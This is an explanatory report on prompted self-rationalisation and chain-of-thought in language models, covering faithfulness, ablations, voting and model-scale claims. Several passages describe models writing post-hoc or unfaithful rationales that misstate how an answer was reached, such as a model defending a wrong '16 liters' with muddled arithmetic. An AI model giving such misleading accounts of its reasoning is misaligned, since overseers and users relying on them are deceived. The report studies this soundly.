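# Prompted self-rationalisation in very large language models, and the evidence that the rationales contradict their context

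## What self-rationalisation is, and three ways a rationale can fail

Self-rationalisation means that one language model produces both an answer and a written reason for it, called the *rationale*. Asked "Would a pear sink in water?", a model could reply only "no", or it could first explain that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so it would float. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* to show a model what a reasoned reply looks like.

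A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the reply is complete. The text a user gives the model is the *prompt*. The computation uses numbers called *parameters*, which the model's developers set by training it on a large amount of writing. T5-Base, a small model used in many early experiments, has about 220 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

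Developers can get rationales out of such a model in two ways. The first is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples of the task and so changing its parameters. The second is prompted self-rationalisation, which leaves the parameters alone (the model is *frozen*) and puts a few worked examples into the prompt before the new question. If the pear example and some others like it come before a new yes-or-no question, the most likely continuation is a reason followed by a yes or a no.

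Self-rationalisation is attractive because a bare answer can be hard to use. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that answers "none" when asked which linguist invented the lightbulb. The answer looks like a malfunction until the model adds that Edison invented the lightbulb and was not a linguist.

### The questions researchers use

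Most of the experiments run on a handful of public datasets, and five of them recur:

- **CommonsenseQA** holds 12,247 multiple-choice questions that call for everyday knowledge, such as where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people are. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, had crowd workers write them around related concepts from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense relations.
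- **StrategyQA** holds yes-or-no questions, the pear among them, for which the model has to work out by itself which facts matter.
- **e-SNLI** holds pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added human-written explanations to an older collection of some 570,000 such pairs.
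- **HotpotQA** holds questions about supplied paragraphs, where the answer depends on facts from more than one of them. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, used a harder version with two supporting paragraphs and two decoys per question.
- **GSM8K** holds math word problems, of the sort where a cafeteria uses up some apples, buys more, and the model must say how many are left.

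### Three paradigms and what they cost

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, sort the methods for producing free-text rationales into three paradigms: fine-tuned self-rationalisation, prompted self-rationalisation, and a pipeline of two models. (PINTO is also the name of their own system, which has a frozen model write the rationales and a small fine-tuned one choose the answer.)

In fine-tuned self-rationalisation, developers train a single model to write the answer and the rationale as one stretch of text. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) did this in *WT5?!* by putting the word "explain" in front of the input and training T5 to write the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. For a film review that complained about the acting, the target text was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without "explain" in the input, the model gives only the label.

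This paradigm needs human-written rationales, often a lot of them. The training part of e-SNLI has about 549,000 pairs, each with its own explanation, and the whole collection took 6,325 crowd workers. Wang and colleagues say the paradigm needs a rationale for every training example. That is a little too strong, since the recipe of Narang and colleagues also allows training on a mixture in which only some examples have one. Even so, it needs many more human-written rationales than prompting does. Wang and colleagues also argue that it reduces accuracy, because the same parameters have to serve two rather different aims, getting the answer right and writing like a human explainer.

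The pipeline uses one fine-tuned model to write the rationale and a separate fine-tuned model to read it and give the answer. In the strictest version, the answering model never sees the question, only the rationale and perhaps the answer choices. This is appealing because if the answering model has only the rationale to go on, the answer must have come from it. One drawback is that the pipeline needs a second model. Another is that training normally passes an error signal backwards through the whole computation, but here the signal stops at the words between the two models, so mistakes in the answer cannot directly correct the model that wrote the rationale.

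Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, quantified both drawbacks by fine-tuning T5-Base in each way on the same data. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a set of human-written rationales for CommonsenseQA questions. The earlier version of CoS-E has three answer choices per question, and the later one has five. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

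| Dataset | Answer only | Self-rationalising | Strict pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E, five choices | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

On e-SNLI, the rationales barely reduced accuracy. On the commonsense questions, the self-rationalising model lost four to six points, and the pipeline lost at least another ten. Bad data may explain some of the drop, since Narang and colleagues found nonsensical rationales in CoS-E. It can't explain all of it, though, because the pattern also holds in the three-choice version, where Wiegreffe and colleagues did not see the same noise.

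One of their examples shows a deeper problem with the strict pipeline, in which the answering model sees the rationale but not the question. The question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the human rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. This is fine as a supplement to the question, but the answering model has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from that remark alone. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave an answering model the question as well as the human rationale, accuracy on the five-choice version rose from 68.63% to 80.84%. So even good rationales often did not contain enough information to settle the answer.

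Older evidence supports the pipeline. Camburu and colleagues hand-graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs of e-SNLI and judged about 50% correct for a pipeline, against 35% for a joint model that chose the label first. The pipeline's label accuracy was about two points lower. The comparison of explanations is somewhat biased towards the pipeline, because they had selected the joint model for its labels and the pipeline for its explanations.

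Prompted self-rationalisation avoids nearly all of the annotation. Wang and colleagues wrote seven worked examples per dataset, and Wei and colleagues wrote eight that served for four of their five sets of math problems. The method requires no training, and the same model can be used for another task by changing the prompt. However, Wang and colleagues say it generally needs "over 100B parameters" to work well. This claim rests mainly on Wei and colleagues, who had reported gains in accuracy only with models of about 100 billion parameters. Running such models was expensive at the time. Marasović and colleagues paid $1,050 to evaluate a single prompt on GPT-3, so they did not search for a better one.

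### The text, the answer and the computation

None of the three paradigms guarantees a good rationale, and a rationale can be good in some respects but not in others. Suppose a passage reads, "The museum closes on Mondays. The library next door opens every day. Ada is in town on Monday only." The question is whether Ada can visit the museum, and the right answer is no.

*Grounding* is agreement between the rationale and the input text (Ye and Durrett call this factuality). *Consistency* means that the answer follows from the rationale, as a human reader would judge it. Suppose a model writes "The museum opens every day, so Ada can visit it on Monday" and answers yes. This rationale is consistent but ungrounded, because the answer follows from it but it contradicts the passage. Now suppose the model writes "The museum closes on Mondays, and Ada is in town on Monday only" and again answers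 yes. This rationale is grounded but inconsistent, because the passage supports all of it but it implies that the answer is no.

Neither property is sharply defined. Grounding is easiest to judge when the input contains the relevant facts. The question about the pear doesn't mention density, so a rationale can be true or false about pears, but there is hardly any text for it to misstate. Ye and Durrett left e-SNLI out of their grounding scores for a similar reason, since its explanations often rely on outside knowledge. Consistency can depend on the input as well as on the rationale. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

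*Faithfulness* concerns the computation behind the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose the model correctly answers no in Ada's case, and writes that the museum closes on Mondays and that Ada is in town on Monday only. Suppose also that it answers no to nearly every question of the form "Can someone visit somewhere?", because most such questions in its training data had that answer, and that it would have said no here whatever closing day the passage gave. The rationale is grounded and consistent, but it is unfaithful because the closing day did not affect the answer.

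The reverse can also happen. The model that wrote "The museum opens every day" may really have attached the library's opening hours to the museum and derived its yes from them. In that case the rationale is wrong about the museum but accurately reports how the model reached its answer. One could check by editing the passage so that the library closes on Mondays too. If the answer changes to no, it depended on the library's hours. For somebody trying to repair the model, this ungrounded rationale is more useful than the flawless one in the previous paragraph, because it identifies the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg make the related argument that a test of faithfulness should not rely on the correct answers, because wrong predictions need explaining just as much as right ones.

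### Why a convincing rationale proves little

*Plausibility* is how well a rationale satisfies a human reader, regardless of what produced the answer. Researchers measure it by asking people. Marasović and colleagues asked annotators whether an explanation justified the answer, and converted the four possible responses, from "no" to "yes", into scores from 0 to 1. Multiplied by 100, the scores averaged about 51 for GPT-3's explanations and about 76 for human-written ones.

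Plausibility does not always accompany the other properties. A reader who has not read the passage about Ada will find "The museum opens every day" convincing. If the model that habitually answers no wrote "Questions like this usually have the answer no", the rationale would be faithful but unconvincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people do their jobs without being faithful. They imagine a system whose explanations are highlighted words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the better-looking ones accompany correct answers,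 but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached those answers.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when the reader acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. This may be the worst outcome, since a clumsy explanation would at least have put the judge on guard. Narang and colleagues warned of this risk in their own method, noting that the model might simply make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

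Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will diverge from the computation on some inputs, which means a counterexample can always be found. It is more useful to know how faithful the explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, but this is still hard to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

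"Faithfulness" can mean agreement with the input or with the model's actual computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that older work on text generation used the first meaning, which this report calls grounding, and then adopts the second. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) combines them in a single criterion, which asks whether the model's actual computation *or* the provided evidence supports the rationale. The museum rationale that came from misreading the library's hours would be supported by the computation but not by the evidence.

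## How a prompt makes a frozen model write a rationale

### From worked examples to the next token

A prompt for self-rationalisation is usually a list of triples, each with an input, a rationale and an answer, followed by a new input alone. Wei and colleagues illustrate the format with two math problems. In the worked example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The rationale is that he started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11, and it is followed by "The answer is 11." The new problem is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more.

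If the reply to the tennis-ball problem is only "The answer is 11", the model also gives only a number for the cafeteria problem, and it gives the wrong one, 27. If the reply includes the rationale, the model writes that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. The two prompts are otherwise identical. Wei and colleagues' experiments used longer prompts of the same kind, with eight short problems about things such as trees, parked cars and chocolates.

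A model writes text one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word. Wei and colleagues used *greedy decoding*, which always adds the most probable token. After some steps the text contains "23 - 20 =", and the most probable next token is "3". The 3 is then part of the text, like the 23 in the question, and the remaining sum is only 3 + 6. Without the rationale, the model would have to get from 23, 20 and 6 to 9 in the computation for the answer, with no intermediate result in the text.

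Let x be the whole prompt, including the worked examples, and let t1 to tK be the tokens of the reply. The probability of the reply is a product with one factor per token:

p(t1, …, tK | x) = p(t1 | x) × p(t2 | x, t1) × … × p(tK | x, t1, …, tK-1)

The model generates the rationale and the answer through the same computation and has no special component for explaining itself. It picks up the phrase "The answer is" from the examples in the prompt, and the researchers' software uses that phrase to find the numerical answer.

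How much the wording of the examples matters depends on the task. Three of the co-authors each wrote rationales for the same eight problems, and with these LaMDA 137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved between 14.3% and 17.6% of GSM8K. It solved 11.1% with deliberately terse rationales and 6.5% with none. Wording mattered more when the task was to say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. LaMDA got 99.6% with one author's rationales and 71.4% with another's, where guessing would give 50%. Two co-authors could not write any rationales that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote some that led to perfect performance. So for some tasks the examples have to contain a workable procedure, and a general cue to explain is not enough. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the coin examples already give the full solution and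 the model only has to repeat it with new names.

### Rationale first or answer first

Write r for the rationale and a for the answer. The model can produce them in either order, which Ye and Durrett call explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain:

Explain-then-predict: p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

Predict-then-explain: p(r, a | x) = p(a | x) p(r | x, a)

These two products describe different distributions because x differs between them. A prompt whose examples put the answer first is a different text from one whose examples put the rationale first. For any single probability distribution, the two products would be equal.

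Marasović and colleagues used the answer-first order, in which the model writes the answer, then "because", then the explanation. Under greedy decoding, the model builds the answer from x by taking the most probable token at each step, before any of the rationale exists. The program never revises a token, so the rationale it writes afterwards cannot change the answer. As Ye and Durrett point out, the rationales in the worked examples can still affect the answer, because they are part of x.

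This argument depends on the decoding method. Some methods compare whole replies and return the one with the highest total probability. Suppose that, in the example of Ada and the museum, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, and the likeliest rationale has a probability of 0.2 after "yes" and 0.4 after "no". Greedy decoding returns "yes". A search over whole replies compares 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 with 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 and returns "no". The rationale affects the answer even though it comes second, because the likeliest rationale for "no" is more probable than the likeliest one for "yes".

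A *post-hoc rationalisation* is a rationale that a model writes to support an answer it has already settled on. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks. The right answer is 15 litres. The model opened with "16 liters", worked out 6 + 9 = 15 a few lines later, and then continued with muddled arithmetic until it had reaffirmed 16. Every token after "16 liters" was conditional on it. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show a contrast between models, so the example isn't evidence of how often this happens. A rationale written after the answer can still be faithful if it correctly reports what the answer was based on.

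When the rationale comes first, the answer comes from p(a | x, r), so the rationale can change the answer. If the model had written 23 - 20 = 4 in the cafeteria problem, it would probably have gone on to 4 + 6 = 10. But the model can also compute an answer directly from the question, which is still in the text. In the extreme case, p(a | x, r) is the same for every r, and the rationale has no effect on the answer. The model that answers "no" to nearly every question about visiting somewhere would be like this, even if it wrote out the museum's closing day first. The strict pipeline is the other extreme, where the answer depends on r alone. A prompted model can be anywhere between these extremes, and its position can vary from question to question.

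Wei and colleagues found a case where it is hard to tell how the model reached its answer. Of 36 penguins, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. LaMDA calculated that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, and then answered 12. That is correct, but the rationale never subtracts anything from 36. The model may have done the subtraction without writing it down, or it may have just repeated the last number, and the text would be the same in both cases.

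### What the ablations rule out

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see whether the benefit disappears. Wei and colleagues ran three on GSM8K, each aimed at a different explanation of why rationales improve accuracy. These are the results for LaMDA 137B:

| What the examples contain | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 |
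| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 |
| Answer, then rationale | 6.1 |
| Rationale, then answer | 14.3 |

They ran the same ablations on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and reported the same pattern in a bar chart. Full rationales help PaLM much more than LaMDA. PaLM's accuracy rises from 17.9% with answers only to 56.9% with rationales, while LaMDA solves roughly 100 more of the 1,319 test problems.

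The equation-only prompt tests whether a rationale helps only because it contains a formula. That evidently isn't so on GSM8K, but on easier problems the formula provides most of the benefit. On ASDiv, a set of simpler word problems, LaMDA solved 40.1% with answers only, 45.9% with equations and 46.6% with full rationales. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20, so 9 in total. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. This is certainly a bad translation, since the 20 is a number of minutes. But the expression happens to equal 9, so the model also got the arithmetic wrong, and a calculator would have given the right answer. The example therefore doesn't separate difficulty understanding the question from difficulty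 with arithmetic.

Each additional token gives the model another run of computation before the answer, and this extra computation might be the only reason rationales help. Wei and colleagues tested this with the dots, which add tokens without content, and found that they did not help. But they matched the number of dots to the characters in the equation, not to the length of the whole rationale. For the cafeteria problem, that is about fifteen dots, compared with a rationale of some thirty words. The result shows that a short run of meaningless tokens is not enough for these models, but a longer run might help, or a model might be able to learn to use one.

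Putting the rationale after the answer tests whether the worked rationales help merely by being in the prompt, for instance by activating relevant knowledge from training. The gain disappears even though the prompt contains the same rationales. This is the most informative of the three ablations because it shows that the model has to write the rationale before the answer to benefit from it. On last-letter concatenation, where the model joins the last letter of each word in a name, accuracy is 77.5% with the rationale first and 0% with it last.

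The ablations do not show whether any particular answer depends on what its rationale says, because they compare average accuracy over a whole dataset. Accuracy could rise from 6.5% to 14.3% even if the rationales determine the answer on some problems and are irrelevant on others. A rationale could also mention only some of what influenced the answer. Wei and colleagues say that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remains an open question.

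Putting the rationale before the answer is also not always better than putting it after. When Ye and Durrett compared the two orders on questions about supplied text, neither gave better results on every task and model.

### Prompting without examples

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the worked examples were not strictly necessary. The method runs the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by the opening of a reply, "Let's think step by step", which the model continues with a rationale. The second prompt appends that rationale and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the first prompt, and the model completes it with an answer. The first run produces r from p(r | x) and the second produces a from p(a | x, r), so this is explain-then-predict with the two factors in separate runs.

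The second run is needed because the prompt has no example showing how to end the reply. When the prompt includes worked examples, the model copies their standard closing phrase.

Most of the experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. These are its scores on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier problems with several steps:

| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
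|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with rationales | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On GSM8K, a five-word phrase did far better than eight solved problems without rationales, and it recovered about four-fifths of the improvement from examples with rationales. So most of the ability was already in the model. The examples with rationales mainly got it to write out the steps, although they also added some improvement beyond that.

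The step-by-step phrase did not help on commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, an apparent rise from 12.7% to 54.8% came from the wording of the final line used to extract the answer. The baseline was suspiciously low, since guessing on yes-or-no questions should score about 50%. When Kojima and colleagues extracted the answer with the plainer phrase "The answer is", the baseline scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a later analysis of over 100 papers with consistent findings. Writing out steps helps most on symbolic or compositional tasks, and direct answers do about as well in several other settings.

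The phrase also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning comes before the answer. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) reports adding it to prompts that asked GPT-4 for a numerical score. Sometimes GPT-4 reasoned first, sometimes it gave the score first, and sometimes it gave no reasoning. An explicit instruction to put the reasons first fixed the order, but the scores were still worse than when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Anyone who wants the rationale to be able to affect the answer therefore has to check that it comes first in the output.

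### Voting over several rationales

Greedy decoding produces a single rationale, and one mistake in it can make the answer wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many rationales and answers, (r1, a1) to (rm, am), for the same question and returning the most common answer. In *sampling*, the program draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different replies.

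The justification follows from the rationale-first factorisation. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over every rationale that could lead to it:

p(a | x) = Σr p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

There are too many possible rationales to compute this sum exactly, but the share of samples that end in a given answer estimates it. With 40 samples per question, PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA.

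The right answer can win without a majority of the samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered, so the right one is still the most common. The guide also states that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples, but this isn't true for every question. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win.

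Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole reply. PaLM scored 59.9% on GSM8K with the raw probability, which favours short replies because each additional token multiplies it by a number below one. Correcting for length raised the score to 74.1%, about the same as a plain vote, because the corrected probabilities were all very similar and hardly distinguished good rationales from bad ones.

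Voting makes it harder to say what *the* rationale for an answer is. If 25 of 40 samples end in 9, there are 25 rationales for it, and their steps may conflict. The vote compares only the answers. If a system displays one of these rationales next to the winning answer, it shows the reasoning behind only one of the 25 votes. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not directly apply to essays or open-ended advice.

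### When training took over from the prompt

In the experiments above, a researcher prompts the model to write a rationale, whereas a *reasoning model* writes one because its developers trained it to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers trained the first, R1-Zero, by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the score combined whether the answer was correct and whether the reply put its reasoning between a pair of markers. The training used no human-written reasoning.

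This score did not depend on whether the reasoning was true, complete or readable. R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and mixed languages. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. To make the text easier to read, it also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, though *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that this made performance slightly worse.

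Worked examples have lost much of their value, even for models without this kind of training. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the Qwen2.5 models and other open models on math problems. Most of the apparent benefit of examples came from a scoring error. The scoring software took the last number in the reply as the answer, but models without examples tended to put their answer in a box and sometimes wrote other numbers after it. With the scoring corrected, prompts with no examples did as well or better. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest Qwen model. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from examples.

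Worked examples now lower some models' accuracy. Pushkin and colleagues tested Mathstral-7B, which its developers had tuned for mathematical reasoning. It solved 83.8% of GSM8K with the bare question, 86.1% with "Let's think step by step", and at most 74.2% with human-written examples. With examples that Mathstral had generated itself, accuracy rose to 82–86%, so the unfamiliar style of the human-written examples seems to have caused the drop. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that immediately answered "16 liters", still needed a prompt of some kind, scoring 67.3% with the bare question and 81.4% with the step-by-step phrase. *TEMPER* (2026) similarly reports that twelve open models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with worked examples and 80.9% with step-by-step prompting alone. These are mostly small or mid-sized models from 2024 doing school mathematics, so the results suggest a trend but are weak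 evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Much of the account of prompting also applies to reasoning models. They generate one token at a time, with the rationale before the answer, so p(r | x) p(a | x, r) describes them too, although the prompt is now a bare question instead of worked examples. The rationale can therefore change the answer, but it doesn't have to. If a user asks afterwards why the model gave that answer, the new explanation can't have influenced it, as in predict-then-explain. Voting still works too, and raised R1-Zero's score from 71.0% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians.

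The ablations are harder to apply to reasoning models, because Wei and colleagues ran them on models that had not been rewarded for reaching correct answers through a long rationale. Reinforcement learning, as used for R1-Zero, favours any text that leads to correct answers, whether or not it describes how the model reaches them. LaMDA and PaLM gained nothing from writing a row of dots, but this is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model depends on the meaning of what it writes.

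## Why the method was said to need more than 100 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues ran their ablations on LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. They also tried the basic method on smaller models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters solved fewer GSM8K problems with rationales than without. They concluded that chain-of-thought prompting improves performance only in models of about 100 billion parameters.

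The 2022 results partly support the claim that a model had to be large at the time, although 100 billion parameters is too high a figure. They do not show that size was enough, because rationales did not always help even the largest models. They also cannot settle whether a model still needs to be that large, and newer small models show that it does not.

### Results by size

Wei and colleagues tested three series of models and UL2, a single model with 20 billion parameters. They presumed the sizes of the GPT-3 versions that OpenAI was offering. The figures are percentages of GSM8K problems solved.

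| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With rationale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
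| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |

The highest score of all, 63.1%, came from Codex, an OpenAI model for which Wei and colleagues list no size.

Rationales consistently lowered the small models' scores, but only slightly. PaLM 8B solved about ten fewer of the 1,319 test problems, and no model under 10 billion parameters solved even 5% of them without rationales.

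Wei and colleagues read some of the small models' output and found it fluent but illogical. They point to three weaknesses. Small models are bad at arithmetic. They also fail to copy simple patterns, such as repeating the coin-flip procedure with new names. And they often give no answer that the scoring software can read, because they repeat themselves or never reach a conclusion. On StrategyQA, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 0.9% with rationales. Guessing yes or no would give about 50%, so the model almost certainly failed to give a readable answer to most of the questions.

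Arithmetic errors were a large part of the problem for UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues used a Python program to redo the calculations in each rationale and carry the corrected results forward. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easy word problems, UL2 scored 16.6% with answers only, 19.1% with rationales, and 42.7% when the program did the calculations. The model was therefore often setting up the right calculations but making mistakes in carrying them out. On GSM8K, which has harder problems, the same correction raised its score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so the rationales there were usually wrong in other ways too.

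To see what increasing model size fixes, Wei and colleagues read 45 of PaLM 62B's errors and checked whether PaLM 540B also made them. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a single missing step, and 7 to other faults, including hallucinations and repetitive output. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the wire to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. In another, four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team, and each team has five players and a coach. PaLM 62B counted all 40 players but only 4 of the 8 coaches.

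PaLM 540B fixed a substantial share of PaLM 62B's errors in every category. The overall scores already imply that it would fix many of them. PaLM 62B failed on 70.1% of GSM8K problems, and PaLM 540B solved 27 percentage points more, so it must have solved at least 39% of the problems that the smaller model missed. The sample contains only the smaller model's failures, so it could not reveal problems that only the smaller model solved. The breakdown by category does show that the improvement wasn't confined to one kind of mistake, such as arithmetic. Wei and colleagues caution that larger models usually receive more training computation, so the number of parameters may not be the cause.

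### From 62 billion to "over 100 billion"

None of these models has close to 100 billion parameters. The GPT-3 series jumps from 6.7 billion to 175 billion, so rationales could have started to help GPT-3 anywhere in between. LaMDA goes from 68 billion to 137 billion and PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion, but in both series rationales already helped at the smaller of those sizes, and they tripled PaLM 62B's score. Rationales therefore began to help LaMDA and PaLM on GSM8K somewhere between 8 billion and 60-odd billion parameters. The figure of "about 100 billion" is an interpolation between the tested sizes and is probably too high.

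Results on other tasks are mixed. On two other sets of math problems, SVAMP and AQuA, PaLM 62B lost one to four points with rationales, while PaLM 540B gained about ten. This supports a threshold above 62 billion parameters. But on MultiArith, PaLM 62B rose from 7.3% to 73.7% with rationales. It also got about 85% on last-letter concatenation with rationales and 6.8% without, although Wei and colleagues write that the ability to repeat a symbolic procedure with new symbols arises only at the scale of 100 billion parameters. Even PaLM 8B gained 20 points on judging whether sentences about sports are plausible.

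*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the size requirement part of a broader theory. It calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. A prompting technique counts as emergent if it is useless or harmful until the model reaches a certain scale.

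"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reports that chain-of-thought prompting overtakes ordinary prompting at 10^23 training FLOPs, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Training FLOPs are the elementary arithmetic operations used to train a model. The number comes from the paper's discussion of chain-of-thought prompting and does not appear in its definition of emergence. But the paper's table of emergent abilities lists LaMDA with 68 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs for math word problems, and PaLM with 62 billion parameters for StrategyQA.

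Wang and colleagues cite both papers when they say that prompted self-rationalisation generally needs "over 100B parameters". So researchers observed a benefit at 62 and 68 billion parameters, rounded this to about 100 billion, and then treated that figure as a minimum.

A threshold in training computation also doesn't translate into a fixed number of parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion. The two models used similar amounts of training computation, and both do much better than guessing on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The required scale also depends on the task and the training. Other researchers found that fine-tuning LaMDA to write out the intermediate results of adding eight-digit numbers helped a version with only 40 million parameters.

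Wei, Tay and colleagues did not claim that any specific scale is required, and they expected better data, architectures and training methods to unlock abilities in smaller models. They already had examples of this. PaLM 62B did better than guessing on 14 tasks where LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did not. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions at first seemed to work only from 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

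### Emergence and the choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that emergence comes from how researchers score the output. All-or-nothing scores produce apparent jumps, while smoother scores for the same output show gradual improvement. In their addition example, described by Quanta Magazine, the ability seems to appear suddenly if a model gets credit only when the whole sum is right, but larger models are steadily better if they get credit for each correct digit.

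A similar argument applies to rationales. Suppose a problem takes five steps, a single wrong step ruins the answer, and a model gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others. Its accuracy is then s^5, which is 1%, 8%, 33% and 59% when s is 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose also that all of these models solve 4% of the problems if they answer immediately. Rationales then hurt the model with s = 0.4 and help the one with s = 0.6, although accuracy with rationales rises smoothly between them. The technique still counts as emergent under the definition of Wei, Tay and colleagues, which requires only that the accuracy curves with and without rationales cross.

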